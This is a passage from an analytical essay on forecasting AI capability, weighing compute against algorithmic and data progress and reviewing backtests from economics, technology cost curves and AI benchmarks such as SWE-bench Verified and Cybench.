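| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 31% | 33% |

Compute accounted for between a third and over half of the progress, depending on the family. The total rate of progress varies little between families, and it is close to the 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67) that Ho and colleagues measured directly for the best models.

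The close agreement of the three totals isn't evidence for any of the splits, because b is a remainder, so a lower k automatically leaves a larger b. The totals differ slightly because of rounding and because the assumed growth rate doesn't exactly match that of the models in the sample.

The choice of split therefore makes little difference to a forecast until the growth rate of compute or efficiency changes. If compute growth dropped to 2.5-fold a year and b kept rising as before, progress would be 0.44 units a year using the Llama 2 figures and 0.51 using the Llama 3.1 figures.

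Errors in the compute record have a similar effect. The values of k come from models whose compute Meta published, but b also depends on outsiders' estimates for closed models. If the compute of leading models grew only threefold a year and k is 0.18, compute would explain 0.20 of the 0.57 units, or 35% instead of 47%, and b would account for the rest. Kaplan has said that outsiders have typically overestimated the compute of Claude models, so the record plausibly overstates growth if those overestimates have grown over time.

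An average share may also hide a shift within the period. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the best score on the ECI has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. With k constant, steady growth in compute produces a steady gain, so the formula attributes the acceleration to b. But the acceleration comes only partly from better training, because reasoning models also use more compute when they answer, which F doesn't include.

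### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

All of these estimates treat an algorithmic improvement as a parallel shift, which raises b and so saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. If a new method raises k instead, the proportion saved grows with scale, and there is no longer a unique way to divide past progress among the drivers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old method gives 0.15 × ln(F/F₀) units of capability and a new one gives 0.20 × ln(F/F₀), where F is compute and F₀ is a small amount at which the two methods perform equally. A developer moves from the old method at 100F₀ to the new one at 1,000F₀ and gains 0.69 units. Compute gets half the credit if the developer added it before switching methods, but two-thirds if the developer switched first, because the same tenfold increase in compute is worth more with the new method. Shapley values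 would average the credit across the two orders, but the result would still depend on where the developer started.

Ho and colleagues acknowledged this possibility in both papers but lacked the data to test it in the *Rosetta Stone* paper. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested it with training experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They began with a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones. Most of the modern components individually cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and their savings overlapped. Together with the switch to the Transformer itself, they cut compute 7.9-fold, whereas multiplying the separate savings would have predicted 21.7-fold.

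They then trained Transformers and LSTMs, the recurrent networks that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, which small runs can achieve, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. By contrast, modern and early Transformers improved with scale at almost the same rate, so the components added since 2017 seem to reduce the compute needed by about the same factor at every scale.

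Extended to the compute of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the results imply a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM:

- The switch from the LSTM to the early Transformer contributes 352-fold.
- A better balance between model size and training text, known as Chinchilla scaling, contributes 3.7-fold.
- Innovations whose benefit doesn't depend on scale contribute 2.6-fold.

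The Transformer and Chinchilla scaling make up 88% of the efficiency gain on a logarithmic scale, and both help more as compute grows. In small training runs, all the innovations together cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 100. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of new ideas may therefore have come from developers applying two old ideas at ever larger scale. If so, slower growth in compute would also slow growth in measured efficiency, and an analyst couldn't change one in a forecast while holding the other constant.

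The measured rate of efficiency growth depends as much on the reference model as on the scale. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, which run only part of the network for each token, trained with more compute every year. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold. A rapid historical rate therefore doesn't guarantee any progress relative to today's models.

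These figures are extrapolated from small scaling experiments. The largest Transformer in them had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the scale at which the results matter. A small error in the LSTM's slope would grow large over that distance, although the two scale-dependent innovations still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in slopes by 25%. Their analysis also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. Ho adds that capabilities improved in the year before the review without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale.

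Davidson replied in November 2026 to people who use scale dependence to argue against a software intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems rapidly improve AI algorithms without more hardware. He agrees that scale dependence counts against such a loop but thinks the effect is small, because he guesses that companies measure their progress by comparing each new model with a scaling curve for the previous year's algorithms, not with an LSTM.

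In his invented example, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the company reports an efficiency gain of about threefold. Part of that gain comes from the extra compute. To exclude that part, the company could train a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10^25 FLOP, then estimate how much compute the 2025 algorithms would need to match it. If they would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold, a little below the reported figure.

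A yearly comparison leaves little time for compute to inflate the gain. Once a method is part of last year's recipe, any further gain it yields at larger scale also counts toward compute. Davidson's argument is persuasive for figures from yearly comparisons, but it rests on a guess about what companies do, and it doesn't correct estimates that reach back to 2012. An analyst who combines a company's yearly figures with a k from older models would also leave out some progress if k has since risen, as it may have.

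### Where better data counts

None of these splits gives data its own share. The quantity of data counts as compute, and its quality is part of b. The efficiency gain in the 2024 paper also includes better data.

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the progress that compute doesn't explain. He compares Llama 2, trained mostly on ordinary web pages, with Qwen3, trained with large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge thinks Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't test that. Data aimed at benchmark skills would raise b in the *Rosetta Stone* method much more than it would improve prediction of Wikipedia text. This may be one reason the 2025 estimate of efficiency growth is higher than the 2024 one.

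Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. The most direct test is in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026). They trained models using combinations of public model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and newer model recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Changing both together reduced it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. That is much less than the 44-fold reduction from multiplying the separate gains, so even in this test the share credited to each depends partly on which one the analyst changes first.

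Patel and Han don't expect the ratio of 12 to 3.7 to carry over to frontier models. Careful selection of text matters most for small models, while a large model can absorb lower-quality text and may do worse if strict filtering forces it to repeat the same text many times. Much research on model design also aims to keep very large training runs stable, which saves no compute at 10^19 FLOP. The experiment mainly used different selections of the same web crawl and didn't test the synthetic or expert-written data that leading developers now rely on heavily.

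## Testing a driver with its future values assumed known

The estimates of compute's share of past progress describe models that were already in the data when analysts fitted their lines. A conditional backtest checks whether the relation holds for models that came later:

1. Choose a past cut-off date.
2. Fit the relation between driver and outcome using only data from before that date.
3. Supply the driver's true values for the period after the cut-off.
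4. Use the fitted relation to turn those values into forecasts of the outcome.
5. Score the forecasts against what happened, and score a forecast that uses no driver on the same cases.
6. Move the cut-off forward, fit again and repeat, then average the errors separately for each forecast horizon.

When the test uses the driver's true values, any error beyond ordinary noise comes from the fitted relation between the driver and AI progress. There may have been too little data to estimate the slope well, the slope may have changed after the cut-off, or the formula may be wrong. The test does not show whether anyone could have predicted the driver.

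The comparison in step 5 is informative only when the driver's growth rate changes. Suppose capability rises 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and compute has grown fivefold a year, so capability has risen 7 points a year. If compute grows fivefold again, the compute model and the trend both forecast another 7 points, and no result could favour one over the other. If compute only doubles, the compute model forecasts 3 points and the trend still forecasts 7.

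### Exchange-rate models with the right inputs

The best-known test of this kind comes from economics. After the major currencies began to float in 1973, economists built models that explained exchange rates by differences between countries in money supply, income, interest rates and expected inflation. Some also included trade balances. The models fitted past data reasonably well. *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983) tested three of them on later data.

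Their monthly data ran from March 1973 to June 1981. They fitted each model on data up to November 1976 and forecast the dollar's rate against the German mark, the yen and the pound, as well as a trade-weighted average, at horizons from one to twelve months. Then they added a month of data, fitted the models again and made new forecasts. They compared the models' forecasts with a forecast that the exchange rate would not change.

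Meese and Rogoff gave the models the true later values of every driver, so that poor forecasts could not be blamed on the difficulty of predicting the drivers. In the main comparison, none of the three models had a lower RMSE than the no-change forecast at any horizon. Meese and Rogoff also tried other measures of money, other stand-ins for expected inflation and other ways of estimating the slopes. A few versions beat the no-change forecast for one currency or horizon, but none did so consistently.

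One variant used price levels in place of money supplies and incomes. Its errors a year ahead, roughly in per cent, were:

| Exchange rate | No-change forecast | Best of the three models | Worst of the three models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dollar/mark | 13.0 | 15.3 | 17.5 |
| Dollar/yen | 18.3 | 20.6 | 21.8 |
| Dollar/pound | 10.0 | 12.3 | 14.8 |
| Trade-weighted dollar | 8.7 | 9.5 | 10.5 |

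The no-change forecast was not good either, but it was hard to beat.

A few years of data might have been too little to estimate the slopes. In a companion chapter, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models*, Meese and Rogoff (1983) instead took the slopes from theory and earlier studies, trying between 150 and 660 combinations of values for each model. None beat the no-change forecast at horizons under twelve months. Some did at one to three years, and at three years the best combinations for two of the models cut the error by about half. But the best combination changed with the horizon, and Meese and Rogoff could identify it only after seeing the results, so a forecaster at the time could not have relied on it.

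The models therefore failed mostly because of the relations themselves. Meese and Rogoff suggested that oil shocks and policy changes had shifted the slopes, that the money demand equation was wrong, or that nobody had measured expected inflation well, but they could not say which problem mattered most. Their follow-up paper, *Was it Real?*, found that the dollar models did somewhat less badly on data from the early 1980s.

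Compute may predict AI capability better than these models predicted exchange rates. Exchange rates have no steady trend and depend partly on what traders expect, whereas AI capability has risen alongside compute for years. But the exchange-rate models were also supported by theory and fit past data well, and neither guaranteed a useful forecast, even when the models were given the actual future values of their inputs.

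### Fifty-one technologies

The falling cost of manufactured goods is a closer parallel to AI, because both the outcome (cost) and the driver (cumulative production) have strong trends. In 1936 Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. Economists have since found similar patterns, known as Wright's law, for many other products. The rival hypothesis is a generalised Moore's law, under which cost falls by a constant percentage each year regardless of production.

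Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, compared the two laws on 51 products and technologies, including beer, transistors, solar panels and many industrial chemicals. At every possible cut-off, they fitted both to the previous six years of data, which give five yearly changes. They then forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, wherever the record was long enough, using the true cumulative production. Each forecast started from the latest actual cost. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, had found this more accurate on average than starting from a fitted trend line, especially at short horizons.

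Costs fluctuate much more for some products than for others, so Lafond and colleagues divided each error by the typical yearly fluctuation in that product's cost before averaging. In the vast majority of cases, the two laws' forecasts missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, even though its forecasts used actual future production, sometimes many years ahead. Its advantage appeared mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to average.

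Solar panels show how this happens. Over the 41 years of data, the logarithm of their cost fell by 0.121 a year, while the logarithm of cumulative production rose by 0.318 a year. The fitted slope was −0.380, so cost fell by about 23% with each doubling of cumulative production. Multiplying −0.380 by 0.318 gives −0.121, which matches the yearly trend in cost. If production keeps growing at its past rate, the two laws therefore give the same central forecast.

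### Why the two methods nearly tie

Lafond and colleagues also worked out how large each method's errors should be. For the trend, suppose log cost changes each year by a constant amount plus random noise with standard deviation K. The forecaster averages the last m yearly changes and extends that average t years ahead.

The forecast then has two sources of error. The noise of the t future years accumulates, which contributes K²t to the expected squared error. The average is also imprecise, with a variance of K²/m, and extending it for t years multiplies that variance by t². Therefore

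expected squared error of the trend = K² × (t + t²/m)

For the driver model, suppose that each yearly change in log cost equals a slope times the change in the log of the driver, plus noise with standard deviation s. Future noise contributes s²t. The fitted slope has a variance of s² divided by the sum of the squared past changes in the driver. The forecast multiplies the slope by the driver's total future change, so

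expected squared error of the driver model = s² × (t + (sum of future driver changes)² / (sum of squared past driver changes))

If the driver grows by the same amount r every year, the fraction becomes (tr)²/(mr²), which is t²/m. The slope times r is then a constant yearly change in cost, so s equals K and the two models are the same. Sahal pointed out in 1979 that the two laws are equivalent without noise, and Lafond and colleagues extended the result to noisy data.

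The table gives the driver model's expected squared error for m = 5 and t = 5, in multiples of s². The last two rows use an invented driver that grew unevenly but had the same average growth, r.

| Driver's yearly growth before the cut-off | Driver's yearly growth afterwards | Expected squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| r every year | r | 5 + 25/5 = 10 |
| r every year | 2r | 5 + 100/5 = 25 |
| r every year | r/2 | 5 + 6.25/5 = 6.25 |
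| 0, 2r, 0, 2r, r | r | 5 + 25/9 ≈ 7.8 |
| 0, 2r, 0, 2r, r | 2r | 5 + 100/9 ≈ 16.1 |

If the driver's growth doubles after the cut-off, the expected squared error rises from 10s² to 25s², because any mistake in the slope applies to twice as much change. With s at 0.1, the typical error in log cost rises from about 0.32 to 0.5. The actual cost might then be 65% above the forecast instead of 37%.

The trend doesn't necessarily do better in that case, because if the driver relation is true, the trend misses all of the extra fall in cost. In the solar figures, the driver normally reduces log cost by 0.121 a year and s is 0.145. Suppose production growth then doubles. With five yearly changes to fit, the trend's RMSE five years ahead is 0.76 and the driver model's is 0.73, so knowing the driver hardly helps. With 20 steady yearly changes to fit, the figures are 0.71 and 0.46. To beat the trend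 by much, the driver model needs both a change in the driver's growth and enough history to estimate the slope well.

The slope is easier to estimate when the driver grew unevenly in the past. Suppose production jumps in one year and stalls in the next. If production matters, cost should fall in the first year and hold steady in the second, and that contrast is easier to distinguish from noise than five identical yearly falls. In the table, the uneven driver reduces the expected squared error from 10 to 7.8. More unevenness could not reduce the error below 5, because future noise contributes that much.

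Cumulative production usually grows smoothly, because each year's output is added to a large existing total. According to an approximation by Lafond and colleagues, if production grows about 10% a year and its growth typically varies by 10 percentage points, the growth of cumulative production varies by only about 2.2 points. As a predictor, cumulative production is then almost indistinguishable from the date.

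Uneven growth in a driver also helps only if the driver's relation to the outcome is real. Cumulative production of titanium sponge, the raw form of the metal, grew unevenly, and the typical yearly miss in log cost was 0.075 with Wright's law and 0.099 with the trend. Cumulative production of laser diodes grew far more unevenly, but Wright's law did worse than the trend, with a typical miss of 0.227 against 0.202.

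The formulas understate the expected error because they treat each year's noise as independent. In the data, an unusually good or bad year tended to carry over slightly into the next. Accounting for this carryover, using its average estimate, raises the expected squared error by roughly a third at long horizons. It affects both methods about equally, so it changes the error range a forecaster should state more than the choice between them.

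### Two earlier comparisons that disagree

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) had already backtested six formulas on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. The later study reused much of the same data, and Farmer worked on both, so the two studies' agreement is not independent confirmation.

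One of the six formulas included both cumulative production and time. It fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. Production and time had risen together, so the fit could not reliably separate their effects. A regression of AI capability on compute and release date has the same form, so its forecasts could be erratic for the same reason.

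*Forecasting technology costs via the experience curve* (Alberth, 2008) reached the opposite conclusion, that forecasts from cumulative capacity were "vastly superior" to forecasts from time. An earlier working paper, *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve* (Alberth, 2007), describes the backtest of the production-based forecasts. The backtest covered 12 technologies, fitted each curve to all the data so far, and forecast prices one to six doublings of cumulative output ahead, rather than a set number of years. A doubling typically took two to six years, and longer as a technology matured.

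This may explain part of the disagreement. If production grows very fast at first and then slows, a time trend fitted to the early years will forecast too large a fall in price, while a production curve accounts for the slowdown. Only four of Alberth's technologies had enough data for six doublings, and three of them were memory chips, laser diodes and solar panels, whose output grew unusually fast. But neither Alberth nor Lafond and colleagues isolated the cause. When a driver grows steadily, the near-tie is the safer assumption because it is based on many more technologies and follows from the algebra.

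All these studies take their data mostly from products that succeeded or that other researchers had already used to illustrate falling costs. Lafond and colleagues also kept only technologies with growing production and a significant rate of improvement. Both laws therefore probably look more reliable in these samples than they would for a new technology whose success is still uncertain.

### What carries over to AI

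The algebra applies to any outcome, not just costs, whose changes equal a slope times the changes in a driver, plus noise that accumulates. For AI, the logarithm of the time horizon or a score on the ECI could replace log cost, and log training compute could replace cumulative production. Accumulating noise is also plausible for AI, since the gain from a surprise such as reasoning models doesn't disappear the following year.

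If the compute of the best models grows at a steady rate, compute and release date should forecast those models' performance about equally well, even when the analyst supplies the later compute figures. Similar accuracy in a backtest on AI benchmarks would therefore not show that compute is unimportant.

Lafond and colleagues' version of Wright's law has no separate term for time, so it attributes the whole fall in cost to production. The same omission would cause serious errors in AI forecasts if compute growth changed. Based on figures from the original Llama family, compute contributes 0.27 of the 0.57 units of capability gained each year. An analyst who fits compute alone to the best models would attribute all 0.57 to compute. If the growth of log compute then halved, the analyst would forecast a gain of 0.29 units a year, whereas counting compute's contribution separately gives 0.44.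 Adding a term for time would fix this in principle, but it would also bring back the problem that made Nagy and colleagues' combined formula fail.

AI data have one advantage over a cost series, which has a single figure for each year. Developers release small and large models in the same month, so compute can vary while the date stays the same, and this helps to estimate the slope. The same variation can also make a backtest misleading. A forecast based on release date alone is identical for every model from the same month, so a forecast based on compute may be much more accurate overall just because it separates small models from large ones. It may still be no better at predicting next year's best model. An analyst should therefore score forecasts for all models separately from forecasts for the best ones.

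Training compute may also grow less smoothly than cumulative production, because each model's compute is counted separately rather than added to a running total. In principle, this unevenness makes the slope easier to learn, although some of it in the public record is only error in the compute estimates.

The main drawback of moving from production costs to AI is the smaller sample. Lafond and colleagues could average over 51 histories, but AI has only one. Moving the cut-off forward produces more forecasts, but they share most of their data. The arrival of reasoning models in September 2024, for example, affects every forecast that starts before that date and ends after it. Ten such forecasts might all miss for the same reason, so an analyst who treats them as ten separate tests will be far too confident in the result. Forecasters of AI progress can use the method that Lafond and colleagues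 applied to a milder form of this problem, which is to generate many artificial datasets with the same structure as the real one, run the same backtest on each, and check whether the real errors fall within the range that chance would produce.

Supplying the driver's later values can also leak information about the outcome, because the outcome can affect the driver. When production is used to predict costs, for example, lower costs bring in more buyers, which raises production. In AI, an unexpectedly good model can attract customers and investors who pay for the next, larger training run. Compute figures for the second year after a cut-off then partly reflect capability in the first year, which a forecaster could not have known at the cut-off, so the backtest overstates how well compute predicts capability.

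The bias can also work against the driver. If a better method lets a developer build a stronger model with less compute, a low compute figure goes with a high score, and using the true figure makes the forecast worse. Meese and Rogoff pointed out that forecasts made with a driver's true values need not beat forecasts made with predicted ones when the driver moves in the opposite direction to the unexplained part of the outcome. A driver usually does best in a conditional backtest, but one that fails the test could occasionally still be useful in a real forecast.

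## Backtesting compute against release date on AI benchmarks

David Owen's 2023 study for Epoch AI, which found an average error of 6 percentage points, tested compute as a predictor but not release date. Owen used results on MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, from models of 36 sizes spanning five orders of magnitude of compute.

He first used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss from its parameter and token counts. He then converted that loss into the compute a well-balanced model would need to reach it, which corrects for over-training. Finally, he fitted an S-curve to benchmark scores against this scaled compute, leaving out the models at the top of the compute range, and extended the curve to predict their scores.

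The 6-point error is for scores averaged over many tasks and predicted one order of magnitude of compute ahead. It grew gradually as he extended the curve further. For single tasks, over half of the errors were below 10%, but some were far larger, especially on multiple-choice tasks. Compute still beat a baseline that predicted each task's average score, though that baseline is easy to beat because it doesn't account for any progress.

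Owen gave his predictor the held-out models' compute and split the models by scale, not by date, so a small recent model could help predict a large older one. His test therefore covers extrapolation in compute but not in time. He estimated that BIG-Bench scores would pass 80%, roughly human level, at about 6 × 10^25 FLOP of scaled compute, and gave a 90% chance that they would do so by 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The time between those two amounts depends on how fast compute grows. It is 1.3 years if compute grows fivefold a year and 2.3 years if it grows 2.5-fold.

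### Six routes to a benchmark score

Pimpale and colleagues (2025) ran the same backtest on compute and release date in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They used the scores of 38 language models on six benchmarks covering instruction following, mathematics, science, general knowledge and reasoning. They fitted each method on the earliest models and predicted the scores of the next group, then added that group to the data and repeated the process, for three splits in all.

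The backtest compared six ways of predicting a model's benchmark score. Two predict the score directly, one from compute and the other from release date. The other four first use compute or release date to predict a general measure of capability, then convert that measure into a score. The measure is either the main factor behind a model's results on many benchmarks or an Elo rating based on people choosing between two models' answers.

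The extra step avoids fitting a trend directly to scores on a single benchmark, which have a floor and a ceiling. A straight line describes the growth of the general measure, and an S-curve then converts that measure into a benchmark score.

| Models scored | Route | RMSE from compute | RMSE from date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | Input to score | 0.102 | 0.146 |
| Frontier only | Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
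| Frontier only | Two steps, best version | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Scores run from 0 to 1, so an RMSE of 0.102 means that predictions typically missed by about 10 percentage points. Across all models, predictions from compute had 30% lower error than predictions from release date. For frontier models, the most accurate method started from release date, and its error was 22% lower than when the same method started from compute.

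Even for frontier models, compute predicted slightly better than release date on the direct route, so date's advantage for these models depends on the intermediate measure. Adding that measure cut date's error by 0.043 but compute's by only 0.014. A plausible reason is that the general capability of the best models rises smoothly over time, while models with equal compute still differ in their methods, whichever measure is used.

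### Why the order changes

Much of compute's advantage over release date across all models comes from distinguishing small models from large ones, which release date can't do. Suppose a developer releases three sizes of a model in one month, and they score 20%, 40% and 60%. A forecast based on date gives all three the same score, so even if it correctly predicts the 40% average, its RMSE is about 16 points. Compute can distinguish the three, but someone forecasting next year's best score only needs to predict the score of the top model, which is 60% in this example.

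The frontier results also come from different sets of models. Pimpale and colleagues define frontier performance as that of the best model known at a given time or, when compute is the input, at a given amount of compute. If a small model from 2024 scores 50%, the highest score yet with so little compute, but a large model from 2023 already scored 60%, the small model belongs to the compute frontier but not to the date frontier. Comparing an error of 0.105 on one set with 0.082 on the other therefore doesn't isolate the difference between the predictors.

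Both sets are small. An RMSE calculated from n independent errors has a relative uncertainty of about 1/√(2n), or 22% if n is ten. With ten errors, the 0.023 gap in RMSE between date and compute would have a standard error of about 0.030. The gap would be twice its standard error only with nearly 70 independent errors, or somewhat fewer if the two predictors tend to miss the same models in the same direction. Six benchmark scores for one model don't count as six independent errors, because a model that does surprisingly well on one benchmark usually does well on others. The RMSE of 0.082 is also the best of several results, and a method chosen because it did best on the test looks more accurate than it would be on new models.

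Even so, there is good reason to expect release date to predict well at the frontier, because it stands in for better algorithms and data as well as more compute. Ho and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. With compute growing about fivefold a year, a line fitted to compute alone would place GPT-5 a year behind Grok 4, while a line fitted to date would place it a month ahead, which is much closer to the actual result.

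Pimpale and colleagues used the later models' own compute estimates rather than forecasts of their compute, so errors in forecasting compute can't explain why compute predicted frontier scores less well than release date did. The cause must be a change in the relation between compute and scores, errors in the compute estimates, or chance. The release-date method's result of 0.082 is close to a test of a real forecast, while the compute method used figures that no forecaster would have had.

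Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested more directly whether the relation between compute and scores changes over time. They used thousands of open-weight models and the same six benchmarks. For each amount of pre-training compute, they estimated a ceiling, the score that only 2% of models should exceed, counting models that other people had refined after the original training. They fitted this ceiling to models from one period and checked it on models from the next, across four periods, the last of which ended in March 2025.

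On four benchmarks, the share of newer models above the ceiling stayed within two percentage points of the intended 2%, which means it could be as much as twice the intended share. In the earliest comparison, too many newer models exceeded the ceiling on mathematics and, to a lesser extent, on following instructions. The mathematics ceiling also kept rising at constant compute, so an analyst who used compute alone would have underestimated later progress in mathematics.

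Averaged over all six benchmarks, the calibration error was 2.2 percentage points with compute and 3.6 with a constant ceiling. Zhang and colleagues did not compare compute with a trend over time. Each test also reached only about three months ahead and stayed within the range of compute in the fitting data. Their result supports using compute over short periods for models of ordinary size, but it is weak evidence about a frontier model two years away.

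A July 2026 snapshot in *One Capability or Many?* offers indirect support for the two-step route. Release timing and scale predicted scores on benchmarks of professional and multi-step work with an R² of 0.459, while the average of a model's other benchmark scores predicted them with an R² of 0.771. A general measure of capability therefore helps a lot in predicting a particular score, but the forecaster still has to predict that measure. Because the comparison used a single snapshot, it did not test forecasts over time.

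### Time horizon against compute

A July 2025 forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, compared METR's time horizons with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute rather than with release date. Each tenfold increase in compute was associated with a horizon 4.9 times as long, with an R² of 0.73. Release date correlated more strongly with the horizon, but the post doesn't include an R² for it.

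This is an in-sample fit, so it does not show which predictor forecasts better. It also attributes all progress in algorithms to compute, a limitation acknowledged in the post. Alibaba's Qwen2 72B used about as much training compute as GPT-3.5 but had a much longer horizon. With compute growing fivefold a year, the fitted slope implies that the horizon triples each year, about the same as METR's measured trend before 2024, so the fit is largely the time trend expressed in units of compute.

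Restricting the fit to OpenAI's GPT models made it much tighter but left only four data points. The slope fell to a 3.2-fold longer horizon per tenfold increase in compute. For a thousandfold increase, the line for all models implies a 121-fold longer horizon and the GPT line implies 34-fold, so a long forecast depends heavily on which models are included.

One commenter suggested that compute did poorly because the sample consisted of frontier models, and that models of many sizes would show a stronger correlation. Pimpale and colleagues' results show the same pattern. Whitfill and colleagues found something similar within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share their training methods. Log time horizon was roughly linear in log compute over about four orders of magnitude. Compute seems to predict well when methods stay the same, but frontier models differ in both compute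 and methods.

Other commenters objected to combining pre-training and reinforcement learning into one compute figure. DeepSeek's R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, lie above a line through the older GPT models. Someone who appears to be the post's author later commented that they no longer considered the data relevant, because horizons had begun to grow faster and there were no accurate compute figures for the newest closed models.

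### Forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues also published forecasts for the start of 2026. They used the two-step method, which predicts Elo from release date and then benchmark scores from Elo, partly because the data it needs are public for frontier models. These forecasts are a stronger test than a backtest, since nobody could have adjusted the method to fit the results.

They forecast three benchmarks under two levels of elicitation, meaning the effort developers put into prompts, tools and other software to improve a model's performance. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems, Cybench of tasks from professional hacking competitions, and RE-Bench of open-ended machine-learning problems. They expected simple agents to solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified and the best agents to solve 87%. For Cybench, they expected 55% and 66%.

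People made similar forecasts at about the same time. The website AI Digest asked 421 people, many of them early in careers in AI, to forecast scores at the end of 2025. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey ran | Survey median | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
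| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The starting scores include results that OpenAI reported for its o3 model while the survey was open.

On two of these benchmarks, the survey and the statistical method had almost the same errors in their forecasts for the best agents. Both were about 6 or 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 to 20 points too low on Cybench. A mistaken estimate of the general pace of progress would make the forecasts too high on both benchmarks or too low on both, so at least part of the error must come from converting general capability into a score on a particular benchmark.

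The best score on SWE-bench Verified reached 87.6% in April 2026, according to There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*, so the forecast was about three and a half months early. The scenario *AI 2027* was also too early. It predicted 85% by the middle of 2025, when the best score was 74.5%, as AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* acknowledges.

Part of the shortfall may come from the benchmark. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), reviewers examined 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If the rest are sound, a model that solved all of them but none of the flawed problems would score 84%. Epoch AI had doubted this explanation in its review, because earlier analyses put the error rate at 5 to 10% and 87% of the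 problems had been solved by at least one of the many models it had tested.

OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could recall the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. Flawed tests lower scores and memorised answers raise them, so the 6-point miss is a poor measure of how well anyone forecast programming ability.

The forecast for simple agents was much less accurate. A February 2026 ranking offers a reasonable though inexact comparison because it gave every model the same system prompt, as the programmer Simon Willison notes. Claude Opus 4.5 led with 76.8%, according to gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026), 23 points above the forecast. Pimpale and colleagues expected simple agents to trail the best ones by 33 points, but the actual gap was about four. Test conditions still affected results: scores rose significantly when Epoch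 AI upgraded its agent software, test environments and token limits that month, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

Even the higher forecast for Cybench was clearly too low. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 89% on 35 of the 40 tasks, according to *Cybench*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests. If it had failed the other five, it would still have scored 78% overall.

Pimpale and colleagues warned that their method might be too conservative because it did not account for models using more compute to answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress clearly accelerated on several measures around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024, although it may have sped up less on tasks that are harder to check. A trend fitted mostly to older models would miss this acceleration. Giving the forecast the true training compute would not have fixed the problem, since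 reasoning models gained much of their ability in other ways.

The survey also shows how much a forecast can depend on when it was made. The median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% too low among forecasts made before o3's results and about 10% too high among those made afterwards.

Forecasters predicted AI companies' revenue less accurately than benchmark scores. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Revenue helps pay for compute, so a forecaster who derived future compute from expected revenue could have introduced a large error before predicting capability at all.

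### How to backtest a forecast of compute as well

All the compute backtests above supply the later compute figures. No published AI backtest appears to forecast compute from the information available at the time and then use that forecast to predict capability. An analyst could run one as follows:

1. Choose a target that does not depend on the predictor, such as the best score on a benchmark at a stated date. Every method then has to predict the same number.
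2. Fix the formulas, forecast horizons and cut-off dates before looking at the results. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to METR's data about equally well, and they disagree strongly about the future. An analyst who chooses among such curves after the test can make almost any predictor win.
3. At each cut-off, use the compute estimates and capability scores that were available then. Elo ratings, for example, change as people cast more votes.
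4. Forecast the largest training run at the target date. Extending the past growth rate is a reasonable first method.
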